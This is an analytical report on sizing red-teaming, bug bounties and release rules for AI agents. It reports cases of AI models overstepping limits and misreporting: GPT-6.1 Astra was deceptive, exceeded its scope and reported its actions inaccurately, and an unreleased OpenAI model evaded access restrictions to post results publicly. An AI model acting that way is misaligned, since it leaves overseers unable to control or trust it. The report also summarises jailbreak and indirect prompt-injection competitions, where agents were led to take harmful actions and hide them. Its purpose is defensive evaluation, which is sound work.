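The number of attackers determines how long the delay lasts. In the earlier example, 100 serious attackers spend a total of 5,000 hours on an agent. If they are ten times slower than UK AISI's experts, a seven-hour jailbreak would take them an average of 70 hours, and they would be expected to find it about 71 times. To keep the chance of even one success below 5%, the jailbreak would have to take an average of about 97,000 attacker-hours, or 9,700 expert-hours, which is far more than any published result.

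Delaying attackers is still valuable if the developer can use the time to respond. Suppose attackers find a new universal jailbreak every 10 days on average, and the developer takes 10 days to notice and fix each one. A working jailbreak is then available about half the time. If the developer notices and fixes each one within a day, that share falls to 9%. Making jailbreaks ten times harder to find would have the same effect, so after a certain point it may be cheaper to improve monitoring than to keep looking for flaws.

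Some attackers will also give up, be banned or switch to a weaker model. Switching helps the developer but not necessarily the public, since the attacker may do the same harm with Grok 4.5 for $58. Delay helps least against harms such as data theft, which one successful attack can complete immediately, so these would need a much longer time limit than biological misuse.

### When another hour stops paying

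Economics offers a rule that covers all of these cases. The developer should continue testing while

expected reduction in loss from another hour > cost of the hour + cost of an hour's delay

The discovery curve gives the number of flaws that another hour of testing should find. Multiplying this number by the expected loss from leaving one flaw unfixed gives the benefit of that hour. In the Goel-Okumoto example, the agent starts with 40 flaws and the number remaining halves every 100 hours, so after 200 hours testers find about one new flaw every 14 hours.

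Suppose each tester costs $200 an hour, and two testers work a combined 80 hours a week. If postponing the launch costs the developer $40,000 a week, the delay adds $500 to the cost of each tester-hour, bringing it to $700. If postponing costs $4 million a week, each tester-hour costs $50,200. The table shows when testing should stop, depending on the expected loss from each missed flaw.

| Expected loss per missed flaw | Stop after, if delay costs $40,000 a week | Stop after, if delay costs $4 million a week |
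|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Don't start | Don't start |
| $10,000 | 200 hours | Don't start |
| $100,000 | 530 hours | Don't start |
| $1 million | 860 hours | 250 hours |
| $10 million | 1,200 hours | 580 hours |

A developer can easily measure the cost of an hour of testing and the pace of discovery. It can also make a reasonable guess at the cost of delay, much of which it can avoid by testing while other work on the product continues. The expected loss is harder to estimate because it depends on how likely attackers are to find the same flaw, how many users they would reach before the developer noticed, and how much each user would suffer. One analyst might assume a 1% chance of a $1 million loss, or $10,000. Another might assume a 10% chance of a $10 million loss, or $1 million. At the lower cost of delay, these estimates lead to testing times that differ by 660 hours, and the developer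 can't observe anything before release that would settle which is right.

The developer also has a reason to prefer the lower estimate. Users bear much of the harm from stolen data, so a company that counts only its own refunds, legal costs and lost customers will stop testing too early from the public's point of view.

The rule gives almost no guidance for catastrophic harms. Suppose a mass-casualty attack would cost $100 billion. At $700 an hour, more testing is worthwhile if each hour has at least a 1 in 143 million chance of preventing the attack. One expert could put that chance at 1 in 10 million, which would justify paying up to $10,000 an hour. Another could put it at 1 in a billion, which would justify only $100, and no test could distinguish between the two estimates.

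The calculation is more useful in reverse. A developer can work out how small the expected loss from a missed flaw must be to justify stopping, then let others judge whether that figure is plausible. At $700 an hour, stopping after 500 hours makes sense only if a missed flaw would cost less than about $81,000 on average. Suppose one planted instruction on a popular page could reach 50,000 agents in a day, and each compromised user loses $100, for a total loss of $5 million. To justify stopping, the developer would have to believe that a missed flaw had less than a 1.6% chance of causing that loss.

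## What bug bounties and public competitions add

A developer can still offer a public bug bounty when another hour of paid testing would cost more than it is likely to save. Bounties pay mainly for results, so hundreds of people may attack a product for less than a small team of experts would charge. These outsiders usually find something, but if they find nothing, that is hard to interpret because the developer can't make them try.

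### Anthropic's first two classifier bounties

Anthropic has published the fullest series of bounty results for one kind of safeguard: classifiers, which are separate models that read a chatbot's inputs and outputs and block help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a closed test in which invited participants tried to get a guarded model to answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports on a public demonstration the following February, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Both results are dated, since they concern Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, but they show how differently two bounties on similar safeguards can turn out.

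| | Closed test | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active, of 405 invited | 339 who passed at least one question, of 13,960 users |
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours by the 339 |
| Total payout | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus one borderline case |

In the closed test, nine reports contained answers to more than six questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. No report contained full detail on more than five. In the demonstration, nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic began offering a prize on the third day, so the money may have helped.

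The two results are less contradictory than they look. If similar participants find a universal jailbreak once every 3,700 hours on average, they will find none in 28% of 4,720-hour tests. The 4,720-hour figure is a rough estimate, with a 90% range of 3,242 to 7,417 hours.

Counting people instead of hours gives a similar answer. Each participant is closer to an independent campaign than each attempt is, and 183 failures imply that the next similar participant had less than about a 1.6% chance of success. At that limit, five or six of the demonstration's 339 participants could still succeed. A bounty is one of the few affordable ways to get hundreds of independent campaigns, but even hundreds of failures can't rule out a success once more people can use the system.

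The closed test also used a prototype that was too restrictive to sell. Its classifiers refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, which made them much harder to get past. A clean result for such a prototype is weak evidence about the less restrictive version that customers will use.

Sharma and colleagues received one report that looked like a universal jailbreak. They traced it to a deployment mistake that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it, so they didn't count it against the classifiers. That makes sense for a study of classifiers, but a developer deciding whether to release should count it, since an attacker could have used the mistake.

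Willison (2025) was disappointed that the test's goal was a single universal jailbreak, because a jailbreak that answered only some of the questions would also expose worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues did pay for partial success and published the results, including more than 30 successful reports for the easiest question. They argue for concentrating on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps. If an attacker gets a detailed answer 60% of the time and needs ten in a row, the chance of success is about 0.6%. Willison's objection is much stronger for an email agent, which can leak someone's files by failing once.

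### The flaws that a bounty missed

By 2025 the bounty had become a continuing programme. According to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), an invitation-only round ended on May 18, and its participants moved to a new round for Claude Opus 4. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of the safeguards that bounty participants attacked. The paper classifies a jailbreak as high-risk if it gets the model to answer at least six of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

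| Safeguards | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for inputs and outputs | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty |
| Production version, which also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | None |

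The first row describes an updated implementation of the design that withstood the closed test. The updated system refuses less than 0.1% of ordinary traffic. This time, bounty participants found four universal jailbreaks.

The production version has the lowest rate of high-risk jailbreaks, about one per 200,000 attempts, but that rate is based on a single jailbreak. If the production version were only as strong as the two-stage version above it, the bounty would still have had about a 48% chance of finding at most one. Even if it were as weak as the original design, the chance would be 12%. Anthropic also changed the rules between rounds. For the last two versions, it raised the top reward to $35,000 but paid less for jailbreaks that answered fewer questions, so participants had less reason to report one that answered six.

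Testers made 198,000 attempts on the production version in an estimated 1,736 hours, or one every 32 seconds, so few of the attempts can have been new ideas. By the rule of three, finding no universal jailbreak in that time is still consistent with similar testers finding one about every 580 hours.

The two-stage version provides the best evidence of what a bounty can miss. Its participants found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts, but Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for a wider audience, reports that nobody has yet found a universal jailbreak in the production version but doesn't mention that experts had broken its predecessor.

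In this case, the experts found what the crowd had missed. A crowd contributes variety and many hours of testing, while a specialist team may have tools and patience that no entrant has, so a developer can't assume that an agent that passes one kind of testing would also pass the other.

### Competitions against agents

The classifier bounties tested chatbots. Gray Swan has run the largest public competitions against agents, on a platform called the Arena, where entrants attack simulated products. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition that Gray Swan held with UK AISI in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people attempted about 1.8 million attacks on agents running on 22 models, across 44 scenarios, for $171,800 in prizes.

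Competition participants succeeded more than 62,000 times, or in about 3.4% of attempts. The paper reports a much higher average, 12.7%, because it counts user sessions rather than attempts. Indirect prompt injections worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. Every model failed on every type of behaviour tested. A few of the models were unreleased, but the rest were already on the market, presumably after their developers had tested them. Outsiders could therefore still find a great many successful attacks on the agents of early 2025 after insiders had stopped testing.

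Those numbers don't reflect how current agents perform. Gray Swan turned 4,700 of the successful attacks into a fixed benchmark, and at first most agents failed nearly every scenario within 100 attempts. Anthropic says that by June 2026 Claude models had scored close to perfect for several releases, so it stopped using the benchmark as its main test of prompt injection.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues describe a later competition in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). It lasted three weeks, offered $40,000 and covered 41 scenarios in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. Entrants controlled one piece of content the agent would read, such as an email. To succeed, they usually had to make the agent both take a specified harmful action and hide the attack from the user in its final reply. The organisers concealed the names of the 13 models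 so entrants wouldn't all choose the same famous target.

The 464 entrants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Unlike most real attackers, entrants could read the whole conversation before attacking and knew exactly which action to aim for. But they had only one turn to influence the agent, so they could not attack gradually.

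Successes rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, with no sign of levelling off. But entrants could reuse a method that worked. For example, one person's 63 nearly identical attacks shared a template that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Such repeats inflate the count of successes, as they do with the automated attackers that Zorz wrote about, so the count is unsuitable for a Good-Turing estimate.

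The organisers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had worked against the strongest model transferred well to the others, but attacks that had worked against weak models did not.

| Attacks that had worked against | Success on other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model | 44% to 81%, depending on the model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model | 0% on Claude Opus 4.5; 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5; 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

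Before running its own competition, a developer can save money by replaying attacks that beat the toughest agents available, which takes little time and exposes many shared weaknesses. Resisting attacks collected from weaker models is much weaker evidence of security. An agent as strong as Claude Opus 4.5 would have resisted every attack that worked on Qwen3 but still been vulnerable to the 44 attacks collected against Opus 4.5.

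### One week against Sonnet 5

The card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports a more recent week-long bounty that Gray Swan ran with expert red teamers and 11 new scenarios. The attack success rate was 0.19% for both Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, 1.41% for Sonnet 4.6, 3.08% for GPT-5.5, 6.66% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 14.29% for the weakest model. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were not included because US export controls had forced Anthropic to withdraw them.

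Anthropic tested its own models without the extra protections in its products, while other companies' models ran as customers would get them. Sonnet 5's lead over its competitors may therefore be larger than it appears.

Each red teamer could submit only one successful attack per scenario and model. This rule discourages repeats but also lowers the success rate, so the drop from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 in the earlier competition to 0.19% is not evidence that Anthropic more than halved the risk.

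A week of outside effort still produced successes against the strongest models in the bounty. The success rate against Sonnet 5 was 0.19%, or 19 in every 10,000 attempts. The card's discussion doesn't include the number of participants, the number of attempts, the number of different techniques that worked or the size of the prizes.

### What software bounties suggest

Software companies have run bounties for much longer. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of rewards for flaws in two web browsers. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws in Chrome, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 in Firefox. The programmes accounted for 28% of the fixed flaws listed in Chrome's security notices over that period and 24% of those in Firefox's.

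Each programme cost about $190,000 a year in rewards, and the study concluded that this compared well with hiring full-time security researchers. Staff also have to check every report, which adds to the cost. About a quarter of the fixed flaws came from outsiders even though both companies had their own security teams, so the outsiders added to what those teams found.

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2017) examined 35 bounty programmes in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* They found that a researcher's chance of finding another flaw in the same programme falls quickly, and that companies can hardly raise rewards fast enough to compensate. Researchers therefore have good reason to move to new programmes, where the easy flaws remain. Companies often gain more from recruiting new researchers than from encouraging existing ones to continue.

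A fall in bounty reports can therefore mislead a developer that uses it to decide when to stop. Reports will decline even if the product has plenty of flaws left, because the best researchers have gone elsewhere. Gray Swan partly avoids this by releasing new scenarios in waves. An agent developer could similarly invite a new group each month and count what the newcomers find in their first 20 hours. If that number falls from one group to the next, the agent is probably getting harder to break.

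HackerOne, the platform that hosted Anthropic's closed test, reported in 2025 that valid reports of AI flaws had risen by 210% in a year and reports of prompt injection by 540%. The increase suggests that bounty hunters will look for these flaws when someone pays them to. It doesn't prove that AI products were getting less secure, because many more companies had started to accept such reports.

### What silence means

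If the email agent's developer opens a bounty and receives no valid reports for a month, the agent may be hard to attack, or participants may not have tested it much.

The size of the prize is the easiest thing to check. An expert has a financial reason to enter only if

prize × chance of winning it > hours needed × value of an hour

If an expert's time is worth $200 an hour, a $35,000 prize justifies 175 hours of work when success is certain, but only 35 hours when the chance of success is one in five. At those odds, the universal jailbreak that took 100 hours to find in Anthropic's second set of safeguards would not have been worth looking for. This calculation is only a guide, because some people enter for fun or reputation. But if nobody claims a prize, that mostly shows that a flaw would cost more to find than the prize is worth. Criminals may expect far more than $35,000, such as the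 $5 million that the planted page in the earlier example could bring in.

If nobody claims a bounty, the developer can raise the prize in steps until someone does. The final amount is a rough market price for a successful attack. If nobody claims $10,000 but someone claims $50,000 within a week, the developer has learned more than it would have by leaving the $10,000 offer open for a year.

Prizes also have to rise because the work is getting harder. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan relaunched the Arena in October 2026 with its largest competition so far, on indirect prompt injection. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to red team leading models, because attacking an agent takes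 more technical skill than tricking a chatbot. The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Fredrikson has an interest in promoting his platform, but if he is right, a bounty that produces few findings in 2026 is weaker evidence of safety than one that produced equally few in 2024 would have been.

A bounty's rules can also leave flaws unreported. If it pays only for universal jailbreaks, few people will report a narrow one, and if it excludes payment tools, nobody will be paid to test them. Participants may also target the rules instead of the product. In Anthropic's closed test, many of the most successful reports relied more on exploiting the automatic grading than on beating the classifiers. The number of sign-ups doesn't show how much effort people made, either. In the later rounds, Cunningham and colleagues ignored anyone whose requests the classifiers rarely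 blocked, because some people seemed to have joined for the free access to Claude.

Finally, a large volume of AI-written reports can keep staff from noticing a genuine one. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their cash bounty in January 2026 after receiving a large number of worthless reports, many of them AI-generated. Suppose 1,000 reports arrive each week and the staff can check 200. After four weeks, 3,200 reports are waiting, and a new one will take 16 weeks to reach the front of the queue. During that time, the bounty could appear to be finding few serious flaws because the staff had not yet read the reports describing them.

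Automatic grading can shorten the queue, but it makes mistakes. In the public demonstration, Anthropic found that its grader had refused to judge about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for one question. Most people tried again, and the company estimates that only 0.26% of verdicts would have changed. That error rate is small for a contest, but it could matter a lot if the mistakes included the only successful attack.

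A developer that cites a bounty that turned up few problems as evidence should publish the prizes, the rules, the number of active participants, the hours they spent, and the number of reports still unread.

### The cost of a serious finding

The average reward per finding varies widely between programmes, largely because each programme counts something different as a finding. These figures leave out the cost of running the programmes and checking reports.

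| Programme | Rewards | Findings | Reward per finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's closed test | $95,000 | 9 reports that answered at least 7 of 10 questions in half detail | $10,600 |
| Anthropic's public demonstration | $55,000 | 1 universal jailbreak | $55,000 |
| Gray Swan and UK AISI, 2025 | $171,800 | Over 62,000 successful attacks | Under $3 |
| Indirect injection competition, 2026 | $40,000 | 8,648 successful attacks | $4.60 |
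| Chrome, over three years | $580,000 | 501 flaws | $1,160 |
| Firefox, over three years | $570,000 | 190 flaws | $3,000 |

The competition prices are low because they include every repeat of the same idea. In the 2026 competition, the organisers sorted the attempts into 27 strategies, which works out at about $1,500 per strategy. That is close to the price of a flaw in Chrome, though a strategy and a software flaw aren't really equivalent.

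Paid testers rarely publish their fees, so this comparison assumes $200 an hour. At that rate, FAR.AI's 40 hours on ChatGPT agent would have cost $8,000, or about $2,700 for each of the three partial weaknesses it found. The six hours UK AISI took to find a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 would have cost $1,200. Experts look far cheaper than the public demonstration, but the experts and the public attacked different products, and UK AISI's testers often have access that the public doesn't.

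Crowd testing costs much less per hour. Anthropic paid the equivalent of about $20 per hour of testing in the closed test and $15 in the demonstration. At $200 an hour, the demonstration's 3,700 hours would have cost $740,000. Most of the demonstration's participants earned nothing, which may be one reason good testers are becoming harder to recruit.

For the email agent, it would make sense for the developer to pay experts first, fix what they find, and then open a bounty before the agent reaches a million users. Experts can find the obvious flaws in days, so the developer avoids paying hundreds of strangers to report them. The bounty should reward even a single theft of private data.

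Suppose 150 people then spend at least 20 hours each attacking the agent and all of them fail. The chance that the next such person succeeds is probably below 2%. If 1,000 people with similar skills later attack the agent just as hard, up to 20 could succeed. Ten expert campaigns could not have shown that the chance was nearly this low for ordinary attackers, but the 150 failures provide very little evidence about attackers better than anyone who entered.

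## Writing the release rule

A release rule states which test results would stop the launch. Developers need to write it before anyone sees the results, because once a product is finished and has a launch date, someone can nearly always find a reason to dismiss the latest flaw.

### What the laboratories' frameworks require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Before releasing a model with High capability in an area such as biology, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm". The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews a report on how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests or find the safeguards inadequate. OpenAI's leadership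 makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

Under the framework, OpenAI chooses how to measure each safeguard and what threshold it must reach. Those thresholds would make a good release rule if OpenAI published them before each launch. Without them, it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice", as the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* puts it. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 even though UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, and the framework gave no way to tell whether that was acceptable.

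Other laboratories use similar language. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, aims to justify releases by "demonstrating that misuse risk is tolerably low". Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 after judging the remaining catastrophic risk "low but still not negligible". *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, says these policies set conditions for halting deployment if a developer's protections are insufficient. Most of the policies don't define "insufficient" with a number, though METR names xAI and Magic as exceptions that rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks.

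A framework can also fall behind the models it covers. OpenAI's 2025 framework required the company to halt development of any model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that Astra might already be at the Critical level for cybersecurity and that it would revise the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, linked the revision to Astra's approach to the threshold. OpenAI slowed its training while it strengthened its safeguards, including a two-week pause in one kind of training for models it planned to release. On September 1, it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it released the model two days later.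 OpenAI was therefore still working out what the Critical level required when a Critical model was nearly ready for release.

None of this helps developers of email agents very much, so they have to write their own rules. If a million users each lost $100 to data theft, the total would be $100 million, less than a thousandth of what OpenAI counts as severe.

### Seven possible rules

| Rule | Who uses or proposes it | How a developer could game it | Best reply |
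|---|---|---|---|
| Test for a fixed time | EU rules for large financial firms, with at least 12 weeks of active attack | Hire weak testers or give them a narrow scope | Specify expertise, access and coverage too |
| Be as safe as competing products | OpenAI, as an exception when a rival releases a dangerous model | Choose a weak competitor | Use the same attacks on the best competitor |
| Find nothing severe in the last N hours | No major laboratory appears to publish one, though Böhme's estimates for fuzzing are similar | Repeat old attacks, or downgrade a finding | Give those hours to a new team and let outsiders rate severity |
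| Keep the failure rate below a limit | Kaur for AI models; Zhao and colleagues for self-driving cars | Count related attempts as independent trials | Choose the unit in advance and check that the testers can break a weak agent |
| Make attacks cost at least a stated amount | OpenAI, without stating the amount; FAR.AI measures it in dollars | Measure only one method of attack | Use the cheapest success by any tester |
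| Stop when another hour costs more than it saves | Standard economics | Leave out the users' losses | Publish the loss per missed flaw that would justify stopping |
| Write a safety case, an argument with evidence that the agent is safe enough | Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as a goal | Decide first and write the argument afterwards | Pay an independent reviewer to refute it |

Parity with competitors is the most tempting of these rules because it lets a developer release whatever the market already tolerates. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its safeguards only if it confirms that a rival has released a comparably capable system without comparable protection. OpenAI must also find that relaxing them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are narrower than Fortune (2025) reported when it said OpenAI would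 consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

This argument makes some sense for biological misuse, since an attacker who can get the same help elsewhere gains little from a second source. But it doesn't work for prompt injection. If a competitor's agent leaks its users' email, that doesn't reduce the harm when another agent leaks its own users' email.

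A release rule that requires no severe findings in the last N hours of testing is easier to defend, but N has to be large. After 100 hours without a severe finding, the 95% upper bound from the rule of three is 3 per 100 hours, so similar testers could still find a severe flaw every 33 hours on average. This release rule works best as a check on the others, because a developer shouldn't release an agent the day after someone finds a new way to steal data from it, however good the average results are.

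Combining rules makes them harder to game. The developer could limit the failure rate for harms it can repair and set a minimum attacker cost for catastrophic misuse. Both cases would require a fixed minimum of skilled testing, and the economic rule would only determine how much more to do. Used alone, the economic rule could justify releasing an agent with almost no testing if the launch was valuable enough.

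### The tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

Test results sometimes stop a release. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and went beyond what users had asked without checking back for directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that it did worse than the previous model in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and the other of whether it reported what it had done.

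OpenAI gave up a lot by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had expected to power ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected a major improvement, especially in handling tasks without human help. Overstepping does the most damage in those tasks because nobody is watching each step.

The reported failures concerned the model's own behaviour, not its resistance to attackers, so a thousand more hours of prompt injection testing might not have revealed them. A release rule for an agent therefore needs a separate limit on its behaviour during ordinary tasks with no attacker involved.

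Comparing a new version with the old one is a practical way to set that limit. The developer gives both versions the same tasks and doesn't need to know how often users will encounter an attack. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in overstepping from 1% to 2%, the developer needs about 2,300 tasks for each version.

This rule allows gradual decline. If each version may fail 10% more often than the last, the failure rate can nearly double after seven versions. The developer can prevent this by comparing each new version with both its predecessor and a fixed earlier version.

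One cancellation doesn't show how high OpenAI's bar is, or whether OpenAI would keep to it under more pressure. GPT-6 Astra was still on sale, so OpenAI could cancel the successor and still have a model to offer customers. It released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days later. A start-up whose only product failed the same tests would find it much harder to cancel the release.

### A safety case built on attackers' time

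Safety cases come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe them as organised arguments, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to release for a particular use. Safety cases reverse the usual burden of proof. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough. Finding no problems is therefore not enough by itself.

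Google DeepMind's paper distinguishes two kinds of safety case. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model couldn't do the harm even without safeguards, while in a control case, the developer argues that the safeguards prevent it. An inability case needs no red teaming of safeguards, but it no longer holds once the model becomes capable enough to do the harm.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful example of a control case for sizing red teaming. In it, a hypothetical developer wants to show that its AI assistant adds less than some threshold of expected harm each year. The attackers are novices with less than $30,000 who each spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

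The red team gets a set of harmful requests and tries to make the assistant fulfil them. For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent getting past the safeguards. It then estimates the yearly harm as

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year and D is the damage from each success. An attacker who invests time t succeeds with probability p(t), and f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to invest. The red team's results change p(t), because the time an attacker needs to get past the safeguards delays each stage by that amount. The developer also estimates the harm that would occur without the assistant and subtracts it.

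In this invented example, attackers make 100 serious attempts a year and need the assistant to answer 200 requests. An attacker who puts in the necessary time has a 10% chance of success.

| Situation | Time needed | Attackers willing to spend it | Successes a year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 40 weeks | 1% | 0.1 | None |
| Assistant without safeguards | 10 weeks | 20% | 2 | 1.9 |
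| Safeguards that take two hours to evade for each request | 20 weeks | 5% | 0.5 | 0.4 |

If each success costs $1 billion, the assistant with safeguards adds $400 million of expected harm a year. A developer with a threshold of $100 million could not release it without strengthening the safeguards until only 2% of attackers were willing to spend the time needed.

The example also shows why universal jailbreaks matter. Suppose an attacker finds one in seven hours, about as long as UK AISI needed for one system's biological safeguards, and uses it for all 200 requests. The project then takes 10 weeks and one day, so the safeguards add almost no delay. But if the developer finds and blocks the jailbreak every day, and each new one takes another seven hours to find, the attacker spends about 350 hours finding jailbreaks over the ten weeks of work. The project then takes nearly 19 weeks, so daily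 repairs restore most of the protection.

Clymer and colleagues include the developer's response to rising risk in their safety case. The developer in their example updates its safeguards every 24 hours, keeps the red team working after release and buys jailbreaks on black markets. If the estimated risk is about to cross the threshold, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. That is enough time in their simulation, where a universal jailbreak takes about three months to push the risk over the threshold. They call the one-month figure arbitrary, and a developer would have to recalculate it for each kind of harm.

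They also set conditions for the testers. The testers are contractors who receive a wage and a bonus for breaking the safeguards, and the developer drops those who do much worse than the rest. None of them own shares in the company, since a shareholder might prefer the launch to go ahead. They have at least as much information and access as a real novice would. The developer measures account bans separately, so that testers don't waste days replacing accounts, then adds the delay from bans to the testers' times.

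This is a big advance on reporting hours alone, because it connects a tester's time to the release decision. But much of the underlying evidence is expert judgement. Someone has to estimate how many people will attempt an attack and how long they will persist, and there is little data on either. Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", though they think it is generally better than no model.

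The method also doesn't suit harms that take only a few requests or happen too quickly for the developer to respond. Data theft by prompt injection has both features, so an email agent needs a different argument. OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on the day it confirmed the GPT-6.1 Astra decision. The paper calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. It also proposes requiring structured safety documents much earlier than release, before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

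### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, the developer starts with few users and narrow permissions, monitors the results, and expands only if they meet conditions it set in advance. The first users can be the developer's own staff. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

Internal use can reveal problems that earlier tests missed. OpenAI described an unreleased model, built to work for long periods, that got around restrictions on outside access and posted its results publicly, despite instructions to share them only on the company's Slack. OpenAI took the system down for further testing. The newsletter thezvi quotes an OpenAI employee who welcomed that decision, even though the system was popular and losing it slowed internal work.

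Monitoring must be fast enough to limit the damage. For its own research systems, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert is of the most serious kind, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The developer of an email agent could copy this rule to limit how many agents one malicious page can reach. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, so a small developer would have to include the cost of monitoring in its prices.

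The developer also needs a list of changes that trigger new tests. OpenAI's framework requires a new assessment for every frontier model the company plans to release, for agents that substantially extend what AI can do, and for changes that make an earlier safety report "no longer reasonably applicable". The last condition is open to interpretation, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. An email agent's developer could list more specific changes.

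| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model | Everything, including a new human campaign and a new pilot |
| New tool or wider permission | Every combination of entry point and harm that it affects |
| New written instructions for the agent | Past attacks and fresh variations, run automatically before the change goes live |
| Weaker confirmation rules | Every harm that the old confirmations were meant to stop |
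| Ten times as many users, or a jump in detected attacks | The exposure estimate and the failure limit based on it |

A product team may change the agent's written instructions, or prompt, several times a week, so the rule should require an automated test for each change. If it required a six-week campaign each time, people would soon ignore it. A developer that builds on another company's model should also lock the version it uses, since otherwise that company could change the model without triggering any test.

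### A plan for the email agent

Suppose the email agent's developer has finished its paid testing and fixed what the testers found. It starts a pilot with 1,000 users who each give the agent 5 tasks a day for 30 days, a total of 150,000 tasks. If there are no incidents, the rule of three puts the incident rate below 1 in 50,000 tasks. But a million users would give the agent 5 million tasks a day, and the same rate would allow up to 100 incidents a day.

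The developer needs 15 million clean tasks to rule out more than one incident a day at full scale. It can reach that number by multiplying the number of users by ten after each clean month. It should not widen the agent's permissions at the same time, because a month of safely drafting emails is little evidence that the agent can safely send them.

| Month | Users | What the agent may do | Highest plausible incident rate after a clean month | What that rate allows next |
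|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | Read email and draft replies | 1 in 50,000 tasks | Unknown, because the permissions change |
| 2 | 1,000 | Also send email and change the calendar, with confirmation | 1 in 50,000 | 1 incident a day among 10,000 users |
| 3 | 10,000 | No change | 1 in 500,000 | 1 a day among 100,000 users |
| 4 | 100,000 | No change | 1 in 5 million | 1 a day among 1 million users |

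Several permissions should wait until after month 4, and each should have its own pilot. These include sending email without confirmation, making payments, and browsing the open web while the agent has access to private email. Browsing exposes the agent to more planted instructions and gives it another way to send data out. Permanent deletion could wait indefinitely, since moving messages to a bin for 30 days gives users nearly the same benefit.

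Holding back permissions also gives the developer something close to an inability case, because an agent can't leak information it has no way to send out. OpenAI's framework allows a similar claim, that restricted permissions leave a misaligned model unable to cause the harm. The developer still has to test that the software enforces those limits, but ordinary penetration testers know how to do that.

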